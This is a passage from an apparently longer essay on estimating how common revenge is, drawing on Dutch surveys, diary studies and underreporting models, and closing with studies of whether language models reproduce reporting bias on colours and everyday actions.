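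The avengers also judged themselves leniently. On a severity scale from 1 to 7, they rated the wrong done to them 5.86 on average and their own revenge 2.80. Independent raters who read the same stories rated the two nearly the same, at 3.26 and 3.32. Elshout (2017), in *Your act is worse than mine*, found that the victims of revenge have the opposite bias, so each side thinks the other behaved worse. An act of revenge may therefore look more or less severe in a blog post depending on which of the two people wrote it.

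### The revenge that people retell

Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers, covered the survey selectively. Its article *Researching revenge, one payback story at a time* gives three examples of what the avengers did: damaging a car, spreading secrets and trying to get someone fired. These belong to categories that made up only 23% of the acts. The most common kind of revenge, ignoring or rejecting the offender, is not among the examples. Elshout also told the newspaper that people often wait months or years to take revenge, although the most common delay was between a week and a month.

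Researchers also cite extreme cases when they explain why their subject matters. Elshout and colleagues begin their paper on what leads to revenge by mentioning rape, murder, school shootings and mass murder. This is reasonable because these acts most need preventing, but a reader who stopped after the first page would be misled about what the Dutch participants had done.

Some people do kill for revenge. McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, cite figures that attribute 42% of New York's homicides in 2012 to revenge. If the same share applied to the roughly 22,400 American homicides in 2023, about 9,400 of them would have been revenge killings, or one for every 36,000 Americans. Over 60 years of adult life, and assuming that each killer kills once, about one person in 600 would kill for revenge. By comparison,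 one in four Dutch people say they have taken revenge of some kind. Because the Dutch kill each other much less often than Americans do, the gap between revenge killing and revenge of any kind is probably wider within the Netherlands.

In the Dutch data, Elshout and colleagues found that people who described taking revenge did not report more severe wrongs than people who described wanting revenge but not taking it. The avengers were more likely to have had an opportunity, and their stories more often involved social exclusion. Retold revenge also tends to follow a terrible wrong, which suggests a link between severity and taking revenge that these data do not support. Everyone in the comparison had felt vengeful, though, so a severe wrong might still make someone more likely to want revenge.

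### What people do on the day

People forget small wrongs and what they did about them, so a question about a whole lifetime will miss most of them. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem by sending 257 Dutch adults a short survey at seven each evening for two weeks. They asked whether anyone had done something wrong that day that affected the participant personally, and whether the participant had seen or heard of a wrong against someone else. The wrong could be as minor as a friend's lie. Participants reported 1,507 violations according to the abstract, or 1,468 according to the methods section.

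Participants told someone else about the behaviour in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%. One person could do all three. When participants were present at the time, and so could object, they confronted the offender in 42.6% of cases.

Molho and colleagues call all three responses punishment, but none of them is the same as revenge:

- Telling someone else covers a woman who tries to ruin a colleague's name. It also covers a woman who tells her husband over dinner about a man who jumped the queue, which does the man no harm.
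- Confronting covers a punch, and it also covers asking a neighbour to turn the music down.
- Avoiding someone may be meant to hurt, or may just be a way to stay safe.

In many cases the victim was somebody else, so the participant had nothing personal to avenge. Molho and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of punishment probably includes behaviour that left the offender no worse off.

Their own results give another reason not to treat confrontation as revenge. Participants felt less desire to punish people they valued more, yet were more likely to confront them. Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues (2018), in *Moral punishment in everyday life*, likewise found that people wanted milder punishment for offenders close to them. Confrontation makes more sense as an attempt to get a friend or partner to stop the offending behavior. If people confronted others mainly to hurt them, they should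 do it less to those they care about.

An evening survey also misses delayed revenge, because it records only what people do within hours of the offence. Nearly half of the Dutch avengers waited a week or more. Molho and colleagues asked again one to two weeks later, but fewer than three quarters of the participants replied.

The diary comes close to measuring how often people mention a wrong in conversation, at least on the day it happens. Participants told others about nearly half of the wrongs they reported. But they reported only the most important wrong of each kind that day, and they were more likely to tell others about wrongs they considered worse, so the share for all wrongs is probably lower. It is still far higher than the chance that anyone publishes something about a wrong such as queue-jumping.

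### Wanting revenge and taking it

Crombag, Rassin and Horselenberg (2003), in *On vengeance*, asked 513 young people to recall a recent incident that had made them feel vengeful. Only a minority had done anything to get even, and whether people acted was not significantly related to the type of harm they had suffered.

Students in other studies gave similar answers. McGaughey and colleagues describe one in which 64% had wanted revenge, 19% had acted on the wish and 1.6% had used physical violence. In a more recent study, 97% had thought about revenge and again 19% had acted on it. The figures for thoughts may differ so much more than those for acts because it is easier to say whether you took revenge than whether a passing thought about it counts. It is also unclear whether the 19% is a share of all students or only of those who wanted revenge. If it is a share of all students in the first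 study, about 30% of those who wanted revenge took it.

Memory may inflate all these shares. A later review, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Revenge is not sweet*, reports that only 19% of the people in Crombag and colleagues' study who had taken revenge said their vengeful feelings had gone completely, compared with 40% of those who had not. If people asked to recall a vengeful incident tend to pick one that still bothers them, their answers will include too many incidents in which they took revenge. The difference doesn't show that revenge keeps the feelings alive, since angrier people may be more likely to act.

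People also write about vengeful thoughts, which are much more common than vengeful acts. If a teenager posts about a plan for revenge but never carries it out, the post mentions revenge that never happened.

### Good deeds and bad news

Diaries can also record good behaviour, which surveys about revenge leave out. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 reports, 15.3% described a moral act and 13.6% an immoral one.

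Despite the near tie overall, people were more likely to report doing good than doing wrong, and more likely to report that someone had treated them well than badly. But they heard about immoral acts more than twice as often as moral ones. Participants may have flattered themselves about their own conduct, but that can't easily explain why they also reported more kindness than mistreatment from other people. Their reports of what they did and experienced give a rough count of events, in which moral acts outnumber immoral ones. The reverse is true of what the same people heard through gossip and other channels over the same three days.

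The study is a poor measure of how common retaliation is. It sorted acts into categories such as harm, unfairness and dishonesty, with none for revenge, and it ended after three days, so it would miss the many people who wait longer to take revenge. People who had received a good deed were more likely than usual to do one later that day, but Hofmann and colleagues report no matching rise in immoral acts among people who had suffered a wrong.

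### Ever, per wrong or per day

A lifetime figure of one in four makes revenge sound fairly common. A rate per wrong makes it sound very rare, even if it describes the same behaviour. A rough calculation can combine the two Dutch studies:

- Molho and colleagues' participants reported 901 wrongs against themselves in 2,888 daily surveys, which is about 114 a year.
- The average age in Elshout's panel was 52. Counting from age 16, that makes about 35 years and 4,000 wrongs per person.
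- If each avenger took revenge exactly once, people avenged one wrong in 16,000.
- If each avenger took revenge ten times, people avenged one wrong in 1,600.

Most of the 4,000 wrongs would be trivial, and people surely forget many small acts of revenge or call them something else, so the true rate could be well above one in 1,600. The rate for serious wrongs must be higher still. Even at one in 1,600, a town of 100,000 people would have about 20 acts of revenge every day. A local reporter who heard about all of them could fill a daily column with revenge, even though people in the town almost never take revenge when they are wronged.

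Crombag and colleagues use yet another unit, the incident that made someone vengeful. A study of that kind could find that people take revenge after one such incident in five, even if they avenge only one in thousands of all wrongs, because most wrongs make nobody vengeful.

The length of the period a survey asks about matters in the same way. Neuroscience News' *Young People Who Experience Bullying Are More Likely to Fantasize* cites earlier research in which 50% to 80% of university students reported at least one fantasy of killing someone. According to the University of Cambridge, a study that asked 20-year-olds about the past month found that 14% of men and 5.5% of women had thought about killing someone they knew.

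Researchers can mix up these units too. Elshout and colleagues compare the share of Dutch respondents who had taken revenge at any time in their lives, 37.6%, with the share of players who paid to harm others in a single laboratory game, which ranged from 15% to 60%. Because 37.6% lies within that range, they conclude that revenge is about as common in life as in the games.

A yearly rate would be more useful than a lifetime share, and the data for one may already exist. In the questionnaire for *Main Measurement January 2013*, Elshout (2013) asked people when they had last taken revenge, when someone had last taken revenge on them, and what a typical act of revenge would be. Comparing those examples with what the avengers actually did would show whether people think of revenge as more dramatic than it is in practice.

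### Spite with no wrong behind it

There are almost no figures on how common unprovoked spite is in daily life. The questions in the Dutch questionnaire are all about vengeance, and none is about hurting someone who had done nothing. Molho and colleagues asked what people did after a wrong. Some of those wrongs may have been spiteful, but the victim could seldom know whether the offender had gained anything. Hofmann and colleagues' participants may have reported a few spiteful acts of their own, but these would have been counted as harm, along with every other way of hurting people.

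People pay to harm others in laboratory games, but the games give them the chance to do so, and nobody knows how often such chances come up at work or at home. Researchers could ask in a diary study, "Did you do anything today to make things worse for someone who hadn't wronged you, even though you got nothing out of it?" Honest answers would be hard to get, because people who answered yes couldn't justify themselves by saying what the other person did first, as people who take revenge can.

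## Working back from text to the frequency of revenge

Surveys and diaries measure revenge by asking people about it. Someone who has only text can try to reach the same figure by counting mentions and then correcting for reporting bias. Rearranging the formula mentions = N × w + U, where w is the reporting weight and U the mentions of no real event, gives the number of events:

N = (mentions − U) ÷ w

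If we work this out for revenge and for letting a wrong pass, and divide one result by the other, we get

True odds of revenge = odds in the text ÷ weight ratio

The true odds are the number of acts of revenge per wrong let pass. The odds in the text are the number of mentions of real revenge per mention of a real wrong let pass. The weight ratio is w for revenge divided by w for letting a wrong pass.

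Suppose a body of text describes 1,000 responses to wrongs, of which 600 are acts of revenge and 400 are acts of restraint. Revenge makes up 60% of the descriptions, and the odds of revenge in the text are 600 ÷ 400 = 1.5. With a weight ratio of 50, the true odds are 1.5 ÷ 50 = 0.03, or three acts of revenge for every 100 acts of restraint. Revenge therefore follows 3 wrongs in 103, or 2.9%.

| Weight ratio | True odds | Share of wrongs avenged |
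|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

This text could have come from people who avenge nearly a quarter of the wrongs they suffer or from people who avenge fewer than one in 300.

The table counts every mention as a real event. If half of the 600 mentions of revenge are fictional, 300 remain, the odds in the text fall to 0.75, and the estimate falls from 2.9% to about 1.5%. If half of the mentions of restraint are fictional too, the corrections cancel and the estimate returns to 2.9%. If 95% of the mentions of revenge were fictional and none of the mentions of restraint were, the estimate would fall much further, to 0.15%.

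The formula also compares only two responses. Many wronged people do something else, such as asking for an apology, so the share of all wrongs that people avenge would be lower than these figures.

### Two towns with the same text

It would be convenient if the text itself revealed the weight ratio. Two invented towns show why counting mentions can't do this.

| | Vengeful town | Forgiving town |
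|---|---|---|
| Acts of revenge | 3,000 | 30 |
| Mentions per act | 0.2 | 20 |
| **Mentions of revenge** | **600** | **600** |
| Wrongs let pass | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mentions per wrong let pass | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Mentions of restraint** | **400** | **400** |
| Share of wrongs avenged | 23% | 0.3% |

More years of data would not separate how often events happen from how often people report them. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard statistical model, in which events happen at random at an average rate λ and someone reports each with probability p. The number of reports then follows exactly the same distribution, including the variation from year to year, as if events happened at the lower rate λ × p and someone reported every one. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic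 models* (2020) similarly finds that in epidemics, where one case leads to others, very different reporting rates can fit the same series of case counts almost equally well.

In principle, knowing what affects events and what affects reporting helps in estimating how often events happen. Brennan and colleagues simulated data in which one variable changed how often events happened and another changed how often people reported them. Even when the model specified which variable did which, 50 observations were too few to show that the reporting variable had any effect, however strong its effect really was. Researchers usually don't know which variable does which, and *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) warns that its own method cannot work this out automatically. Weidmann found that phone coverage in Afghanistan seemed to increase attacks when it only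 increased the reporting of them.

Writers sometimes say outright how often something happens, but Gordon and Schubert observe that words like "daily" tend to accompany extraordinary claims. One of their examples is a report that students clashed with security forces "almost daily".

A reader who could tell which mentions refer to the same act would have a better clue. In the forgiving town, the 600 mentions would all be about 30 acts. In the vengeful town, they would be about several hundred. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea on residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. They proved that the reports can't separate how often trees fall from how readily people report them if one throws away the duplicates. With the duplicates, it becomes possible. The first report of a tree shows that the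 problem exists, and the reports that follow show how fast people report it:

Reporting rate = later reports ÷ time between the first report and the inspection, both added up over all trees

If ten fallen trees got ten further reports in a total of 50 days, the rate would be one report every five days, so a tree would typically lie for five days before anyone reported it. Liu and colleagues found that residents reported comparable problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

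This works for trees because residents report mostly independently of each other, and Liu and colleagues removed repeat reports by the same caller. Journalists, however, copy each other. The method also works only if acts of the same type have similar chances of being reported. The duplicates would look the same if the forgiving town had really had 3,000 acts of revenge, of which 30 were stabbings with 20 mentions each and 2,970 were snubs that nobody wrote about.

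### Borrowing a ratio from something countable

For some pairs of events, we can calculate the weight ratio because an independent count exists. One could apply such a ratio to revenge and hope that it holds. In Gordon and Van Durme's web text, for example, "won the academy award" appears 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times. If there are five nominees for each winner, each win gets about 17 times as many mentions as each nomination.

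The next table applies this ratio and some earlier ones to the invented text in which 60% of responses are revenge.

| Source of the ratio | Weight ratio | Share of wrongs avenged |
|---|---|---|
| Plane against car crashes, with adjusted counts | 9 | 14% |
| Academy Award wins against nominations | 17 | 8% |
| Homicide against heart disease, *New York Times* | 450 | 0.3% |
| Plane against car crashes, at face value | 18,000 | 0.008% |

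The highest estimate is well over a thousand times the lowest, and we can't tell from Oscars or crashes which is closest. The ratio for violent revenge may be higher than the homicide ratio, because a death from heart disease produces a death certificate and often an obituary, whereas letting an insult pass leaves no record. But most revenge is not violent, and ignoring someone for a month may get no more mentions than forgiving them, which suggests a much lower ratio for revenge as a whole.

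### Calibrating on a survey

A survey that measured how often people avenge the wrongs they suffer would work better. If it found that they avenge 3% of them, the true odds of revenge would be 3 ÷ 97, or about 0.031. The odds in the text are 1.5, so the weight ratio would be about 48.

For the people in the survey, this calculation is circular because it only gives back the survey's 3%. The ratio is useful for text about other people or another year, but the estimate then relies on the ratio staying the same. Errors in the survey also affect the ratio. If respondents had hidden half of their revenge and the true share was 6%, the ratio would be about 24.

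Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, use survey data more cautiously. American colleges must publish how many sexual assaults students report to them, and 42% of the yearly figures are zero. One school with 36,000 students reported none. Bradshaw and Blei used national crime survey estimates as what they call a "tiebreaker". Before looking at the reports, they assumed that the true rate was probably around 4.1 assaults per 1,000 students, with a 50% chance of lying between 2.3 and 7.4. At 4.1 per 1,000, the school with no reports would have had about 150 assaults. They made a similar assumption about the share of assaults that students report, then adjusted both using data from 1,973 schools.

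One could do the same for revenge by starting with a range of weight ratios, such as 5 to 500, and carrying the whole range through to the answer. But when reports reveal little about the true rate, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Brennan and colleagues note that researchers who used World Health Organization estimates in this way to study tuberculosis in Brazil stressed how strongly their results depended on those estimates. Bradshaw and Blei had no full count of assaults either, so they could test their model's predictions against reports not used to fit it, but could not check its estimate of the true number.

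The survey and the text must also use the same unit. About 25% of the Dutch respondents had taken revenge at least once in their lives. Someone who mistook this for the share of wrongs that people avenge would put the true odds of revenge at 1 to 3 and get a weight ratio of 4.5. The rough calculation from the Dutch studies, which assumes ten acts of revenge per avenger, gives a rate per wrong of one in 1,600 and implies a ratio of about 2,400. If revenge made up 40% of the responses described in another text, the first ratio would give an estimate of 13% of wrongs avenged, and the second would give 0.03%.

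### Separate ratios for separate genres

A single weight ratio for a mixed corpus also becomes wrong when the mixture changes. Suppose half of the descriptions in the invented text come from news, where 90% of the responses are revenge, and half come from blogs, where 30% are. Together they give the earlier figure of 60%. If the true share is 3%, the weight ratio is about 290 for the news, 14 for the blogs and 48 for the whole text.

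Suppose a developer adds more news, so that news supplies three quarters of the descriptions. Revenge rises to 75% of them, or odds of 3 to 1. Dividing those odds by the old ratio of 48 gives an estimate of nearly 6%, twice the true figure, though people's behavior hasn't changed. Dividing the odds for news by 290 and the odds for blogs by 14 would still give 3% for each.

Using a separate ratio for each genre protects against this error, but each ratio needs its own calibration. A researcher with ten genres and no survey has ten unknown ratios instead of one. It might be easier to start with a genre in which the ratio can't be very large.

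### Diaries and recorded speech

Conversation may be such a genre. Participants in the Dutch diary study reported mostly minor wrongs and told someone else about 44% of them on the same day. People can mention at most 100% of the wrongs they avenge, so if they mention 44% of the wrongs they let pass, they can mention avenged wrongs at most 2.3 times as often, counting each wrong once. If revenge then made up 5% of the responses to wrongs in a sample of recorded conversations, the true share would be between about 2% and 5%, provided that people are at least as likely to mention revenge as restraint.

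This limit is rough. The 44% is probably too high for wrongs in general, and people may talk about a wrong without saying what they did about it. They may also keep quiet about revenge they are ashamed of, or retell a good revenge story for years. Even so, a ratio for conversation could hardly reach the hundreds unless people never mentioned most of the wrongs they let pass.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest going further and sampling video, which would show people blinking and breathing whether or not anyone thought this worth writing down. A camera that ran all the time would record restraint as readily as revenge, so the ratio would be close to 1. But it might have to run for years. The Dutch participants suffered about 114 wrongs a year. If people avenge one in 1,600, a researcher would have to record one person for about 14 years, or 14 people for a year, to see a single act of revenge,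 and might still not recognise it as revenge.

An easier check is to ask a representative sample of people for the same kind of story that a website collects. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* did this for a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because the forum might attract particular kinds of dilemma, the researchers also asked 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. They sorted both sets of stories with the same catalogue. Doing this for revenge would show how much of the skew comes from who posts and what a forum rewards, but it would not remove the skew in what people remember.

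### What researchers have inferred from text

O'Connor (2017), in *Social Event Extraction*, describes the general problem in much the same way as the formula. Text is produced from society by a process of writing, so anyone who wants to use text to infer something about society needs a model of that process. O'Connor and colleagues tested this on killings by American police, which official records undercount. The Justice Department estimated that over eight years its own programme recorded 49% of these killings, the FBI's programme recorded 46%, and 28% appeared in neither.

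Their program collected news sentences that named a person and contained words about police and killing. It learned from past victims in Fatal Encounters, a database that volunteers compile largely from news reports, and then estimated for each new name whether police had killed that person. The database listed 452 victims for September to December 2016, and the program's articles mentioned 258 of them (57%) by name, in 6,132 places. The program also found 39 people who were missing from a count by *The Guardian*. Deaths that no journalist covered could be missing from both the articles and the database, so 57% may be too high as a share of all police killings.

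O'Connor's team removed part of the bias by counting people instead of mentions. The victims had about 24 mentions each, but each victim counted once. In the made-up town from the beginning, a revenge attack had 1.5 million times the weight of an insult let pass. Counting distinct events would cut that ratio to 50,000, which is still enormous, because half of the attacks were written up but only one in 100,000 of the insults was. This method also works best when writers give names, which bloggers describing a quarrel with a friend seldom do.

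In *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues tried to work out what writers had left unsaid. A sports reporter who writes that Denver won doesn't add that the other team lost. A reporter who calls a man "an Egyptian-born Canadian" mentions his citizenship because readers would otherwise assume that he was Egyptian. Their program proposes rules such as "if one team won, the other lost". It then adjusts the strength of each rule to make the pattern of mentions and omissions as likely as possible, on the assumption that writers tend to omit whatever readers could infer.

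They tested it on artificial reports of real American football games. In the hardest case, the reports gave only 42% of the facts and no report was complete. The program got 85% of the facts right, counting those it had been given, so it recovered about three quarters of the missing ones. But it also learned the false rule that the home team always wins. The method succeeds because the missing facts follow from the stated ones, whereas a report of a stabbing doesn't imply how many other people let an insult pass that evening.

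Using Augur, the program that learned from amateur fiction, Fast and colleagues came closer to estimating how often people do things. Augur's estimates differed from the online workers' average estimates by a mean of 12.5 percentage points, about twice the 6.5 points for a typical worker. The comparison slightly favours the workers, because their own estimates were part of the average.

Fast and colleagues also tested Augur on observed behaviour. They told a volunteer which eight activities to perform, and she wore a camera for two hours while she walked, drove, shopped and ate. Augur detected 96% of her activities, and 71% of its predictions were right. The test shows that fiction can help a program recognise someone buying groceries. Because the researchers chose the activities, it doesn't show whether fiction reflects how often people buy groceries.

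More recent work asks language models to answer surveys as people would, which amounts to using the model as a summary of its training text. The results are mixed at best:

- *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with human survey answers. The average of just two real people was closer to the population's than the models were more than 60% of the time.
- Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, used over 480,000 survey records from more than 30 countries and found that models predicted individuals' answers with 30% to 40% accuracy. This is a harder task than estimating a population's rate, since errors about individuals can cancel out.
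- *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, an older model, exaggerated hostility between American political and racial groups about sevenfold. Bisbee and colleagues blamed stereotypes, which the model amplified when they asked it to play a particular kind of person.

None of these studies estimated how often people take revenge. The sevenfold error comes closest because it also concerns ill will, but it is an error about feelings in surveys, so it can't serve as a weight ratio for acts.

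*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) takes a more promising approach to a different question: how long workers spend on each task. American government data show how often they do each task but not how long it takes. When the researchers asked a language model for the durations, its answers added up to more hours than people work in a week. So they instead asked the model only which task in each pair takes longer, and used survey data on working hours to set the scale.

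Something similar might work for revenge. Researchers could use text or a model to rank wrongs by how likely people are to avenge them, and use a survey to measure how often people avenge a few of them. If betrayal ranked above lying and lying above queue-jumping, and the survey found that people avenge 1% of lies, the figure would be at least 1% for betrayals and at most 1% for queue-jumping. This requires the ranking to be right, and it might be wrong if writers over-report revenge for betrayal more than revenge for lies.

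### Conclusions that don't need the ratio

We can compare the odds of revenge in two places without knowing how much text overreports it relative to other responses, as long as that ratio is the same in both. Suppose that revenge makes up 60% of the responses described in one country's newspapers and 43% in another's, giving odds of 1.5 and about 0.75. Dividing both odds by 50, or both by 500, still leaves the first country with about twice the odds of revenge. But the ratios may differ, for example if newspapers in one country print more crime, so the comparison is more reliable within one genre, and more reliable still within one publication.

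Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed a method for such comparisons in hospitals, where doctors recognise only about a quarter of cases of partner violence. For a patient with given symptoms,

Chance of a diagnosis = chance of having the condition × share of cases that doctors diagnose in the patient's group

The data reveal only the product, so one could double the first factor and halve the second without changing anything. But the doubling would apply to every group, and it cancels when one group's rate is divided by another's. The method can therefore estimate that partner violence is, say, twice as common in one group as in another without estimating how common it is in either. It rests on three assumptions, and revenge strains all of them:

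- **No false positives.** Everyone with a diagnosis has the condition. Fictional revenge breaks this.
- **Equal chances within a group.** Doctors are equally likely to diagnose every true case. Writers are far more likely to report a stabbing than a snub.
- **Same symptoms, same risk.** Patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. For revenge, this would mean that the same provocation leads to revenge equally often in both groups, which rules out in advance that one group is more vengeful than the other.

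In simulations, Shanmugam and Pierson violated the last assumption by giving the group with more cases a higher risk for the same symptoms. The method then underestimated the gap between the groups, but it could still show that a gap existed.

Reports can show a trend in how often something happens only if the ratio of reports to events stays constant over time. The number of sexual assaults that students reported to American colleges rose by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. This could mean more assaults or more willingness to report them, and Bradshaw and Blei's results suggest that willingness did rise. Similarly, a rise in stories about revenge could mean more revenge or more willingness to write about it.

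Language models do not seem to solve this problem. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models' answers about values in 40 countries with over twenty years of World Values Survey data. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but lagged by several years. They understated how much values had changed, showed change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. A model could therefore be roughly right about how common revenge is now and still be wrong about whether it is becoming more common.

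Text is most useful as evidence that something happens at all. One reliable account is enough to establish that someone has burned their own furniture to spite a spouse. A large corpus can also show how many forms revenge takes, although it will include rare, strange forms and leave out covert ones that nobody noticed.

If writers are more likely to mention open, serious revenge than restraint, the ratio is above 1, and the share of revenge in the text is an upper limit on the true share. In the invented example, people would avenge at most 60% of wrongs.

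### When the correction raises the estimate

This ceiling disappears if the ratio may be below 1, as it may be for covert spite. In another invented example, a text describes unprompted acts between colleagues, of which 98% are favours and 2% are spiteful. People thank each other for favours in writing, but hardly anyone writes about secretly deleting a colleague's file. If a spiteful act gets a fifth as many mentions as a favour, the ratio is 0.2. The odds in the text are 2 ÷ 98, or about 0.02, and dividing by 0.2 raises them to about 0.1. Spiteful acts would then make up about 9% of the acts that actually took place.

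The direction of the correction depends on what one compares spite with. Revenge has a natural comparison, the cases where a wronged person doesn't take revenge, but unprovoked spite has none. One could compare it with every opportunity for spite that somebody didn't take, such as a chance to delete a colleague's file. People almost never write about those, so the ratio would be far above 1 and the correction would lower the estimate. Both calculations could be right, because one gives spite as a share of unprompted acts and the other as a share of opportunities.

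Estimating the frequency of cruelty from text requires at least two ratios of mentions to cases, one for shocking cruelty and one for everyday neglect. Suppose a text has 90 mentions of shocking cruelty, at ten mentions per case, and ten mentions of everyday neglect, at one mention per 100 cases. The shocking mentions come from nine cases and the others from 1,000. Someone who assumed that all cruelty gets ten mentions per case would divide the 100 mentions by ten and estimate ten cases instead of 1,009.

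Cases of neglect are also hard to count, even with full information. A guard who leaves a prisoner in an unheated cell all winter has committed one act of cruelty, or one for each night, depending on the unit of counting. Where cruelty is so customary that nobody mentions it, the number of mentions and the reporting weight are both zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, so the text is compatible with any number of victims.

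## What language models judge typical: colours, actions and rare events

So far, researchers have had to correct for reporting bias themselves. A language model might do some of this correction, but predicting text well also means reproducing its biases. A perfect predictor of news reports would mention murders as often as journalists do.

The result may therefore depend on how researchers question the model. They can measure the probability it assigns to a word or sentence, or they can ask it directly how common something is. Tests from before 2025 mostly measured probability. They are out of date because their models were far weaker than current ones, but they show which kinds of omission a model can correct for and which are harder.

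### Breathing, dying and being murdered

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, extended Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing to three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They gave each model sentences with a gap, such as "The person is ___", and recorded its score for each verb that could fill the gap. They also counted how often the same verbs followed "person" in Google's web text. They used published figures, mostly American, to estimate how many times each action really happens per lifetime. They then converted each set of figures into shares of its total, some of which the table shows as percentages.

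| | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 53 | 9.2 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| Breathing | 24 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Blinking | 13 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dying | under 0.0000001 | 15.5 | 3.7 | 16.6 |
| Being arrested | under 0.0000001 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Being murdered | under 0.0000001 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.9 |

Shwartz and Choi scored how far each source differed from real life, with zero meaning a perfect match. Raw word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models matched real life less closely than the counts did. They attributed this mostly to the models overestimating very rare events, and concluded that the models amplify the bias in their training text.

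The individual figures are more mixed than that. BERT came closer to real life than the text counts did for thinking, breathing and blinking. Dying is supposedly one of the rare events that the models exaggerate even more than the text does, but only RoBERTa does so, and only slightly. The web text mentions being murdered about 8.5 times as often as breathing. RoBERTa raised that ratio to 9.7, while GPT-2 lowered it to 4.6 and BERT to 2.5. All of these are far from the real ratio, which is about 150 billion breaths for every murder.

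"Amplify" also implies a comparison with the text each model learned from, but Google's counts do not come from that text. RoBERTa learned from web pages and BERT largely from Wikipedia, where many articles are about dead people. Some of the gaps between the models and the counts may just reflect differences between corpora.

Shwartz and Choi then tested what the models predicted would happen next. After "The man turned on the faucet", one model wrote that water ran in a steady stream, and another that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. After a man received a parking ticket, two versions of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested. In a test with two possible answers, such as whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl, the best model chose correctly 61% of the time. Always choosing the option that was more often correct would have scored 55%.

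The models also judged sentences about disappointed expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", which imply what normally happens. Using these judgements usually made the models less accurate, because the word "not" hardly changed their output. A model with that weakness would get little information about how common revenge is from "he didn't even retaliate".

### The colour of a banana

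Shwartz and Choi had models fill in missing colours, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, which also mentions unusual cases such as blue cats. Typical colours are easier to establish without text than the frequency of murder or revenge, because almost everyone has seen bananas and can say what colour they usually are.

To get a human standard for comparison, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. They included spinach in every batch to catch people clicking at random, and rejected anyone who did not rate it mostly green. In Google's book collection, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

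They then tested 14 models trained only on text. For objects with one typical colour, the models amplified the skew by 5.23% on average, meaning that their colour rankings matched people's slightly less well than word counts did. The models amplified the skew by 6.26% for objects with two to four typical colours, and reduced it by a negligible 0.21% for things like shirts and cars, which come in any colour. The models' colours also correlated more strongly with the text than with people's answers (0.63 against 0.40 for single-colour objects).

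The best version of RoBERTa was an exception to these averages, matching people better than word counts did in all three groups. However, Paik and colleagues tried several phrasings and kept the most successful one for each object, which inflates every model's results.

Learning from pictures helped models match people's judgements of objects' colours. Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers to read colours out of each model. For objects left out of this training, the classifiers for CLIP, which learned from captioned images, reached a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. The best results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were 0.54 and 0.55.

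A year later, size turned out to matter a great deal. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put the same objects to much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and the model's favourite colour counted as its answer. These are the percentages of single-colour objects that each got right:

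| | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 43.9 | – |
| GPT-3, smallest | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3, largest | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM, smallest | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM, largest | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The largest models did nearly twice as well as word counts. Their judgements also began to resemble people's more than text, while those of smaller models were still closer to text. Of ten mistakes by the largest PaLM model that Liu and colleagues examined, only one, red picnic baskets, was clearly wrong.

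As the second column shows, PaLM scored almost 28 points higher after seeing five examples of the task, so it must already have learned colours that it didn't give when asked without examples. A poor answer to a single question is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing.

It is less clear how the large models did this. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have learned what "most" does in a sentence, or memorised longer passages that give the typical colour. Their word counts included only colours placed directly before an object, so they missed phrases like "as red as a tomato" and "lemon yellow", which writers often use to describe other things even if they rarely call a lemon yellow.

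Estimating how common revenge is would also require more than this test did. A model got full marks for naming the most common colour, however wrong it was about the rest. By the same standard, a model would pass a test on how people respond to insults if it ranked letting them go as the most common response, whether it put revenge at 0.1% or at 40%. On the full range of colours, the largest PaLM's correlation with people was only 0.66.

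### Impossible and merely unlikely

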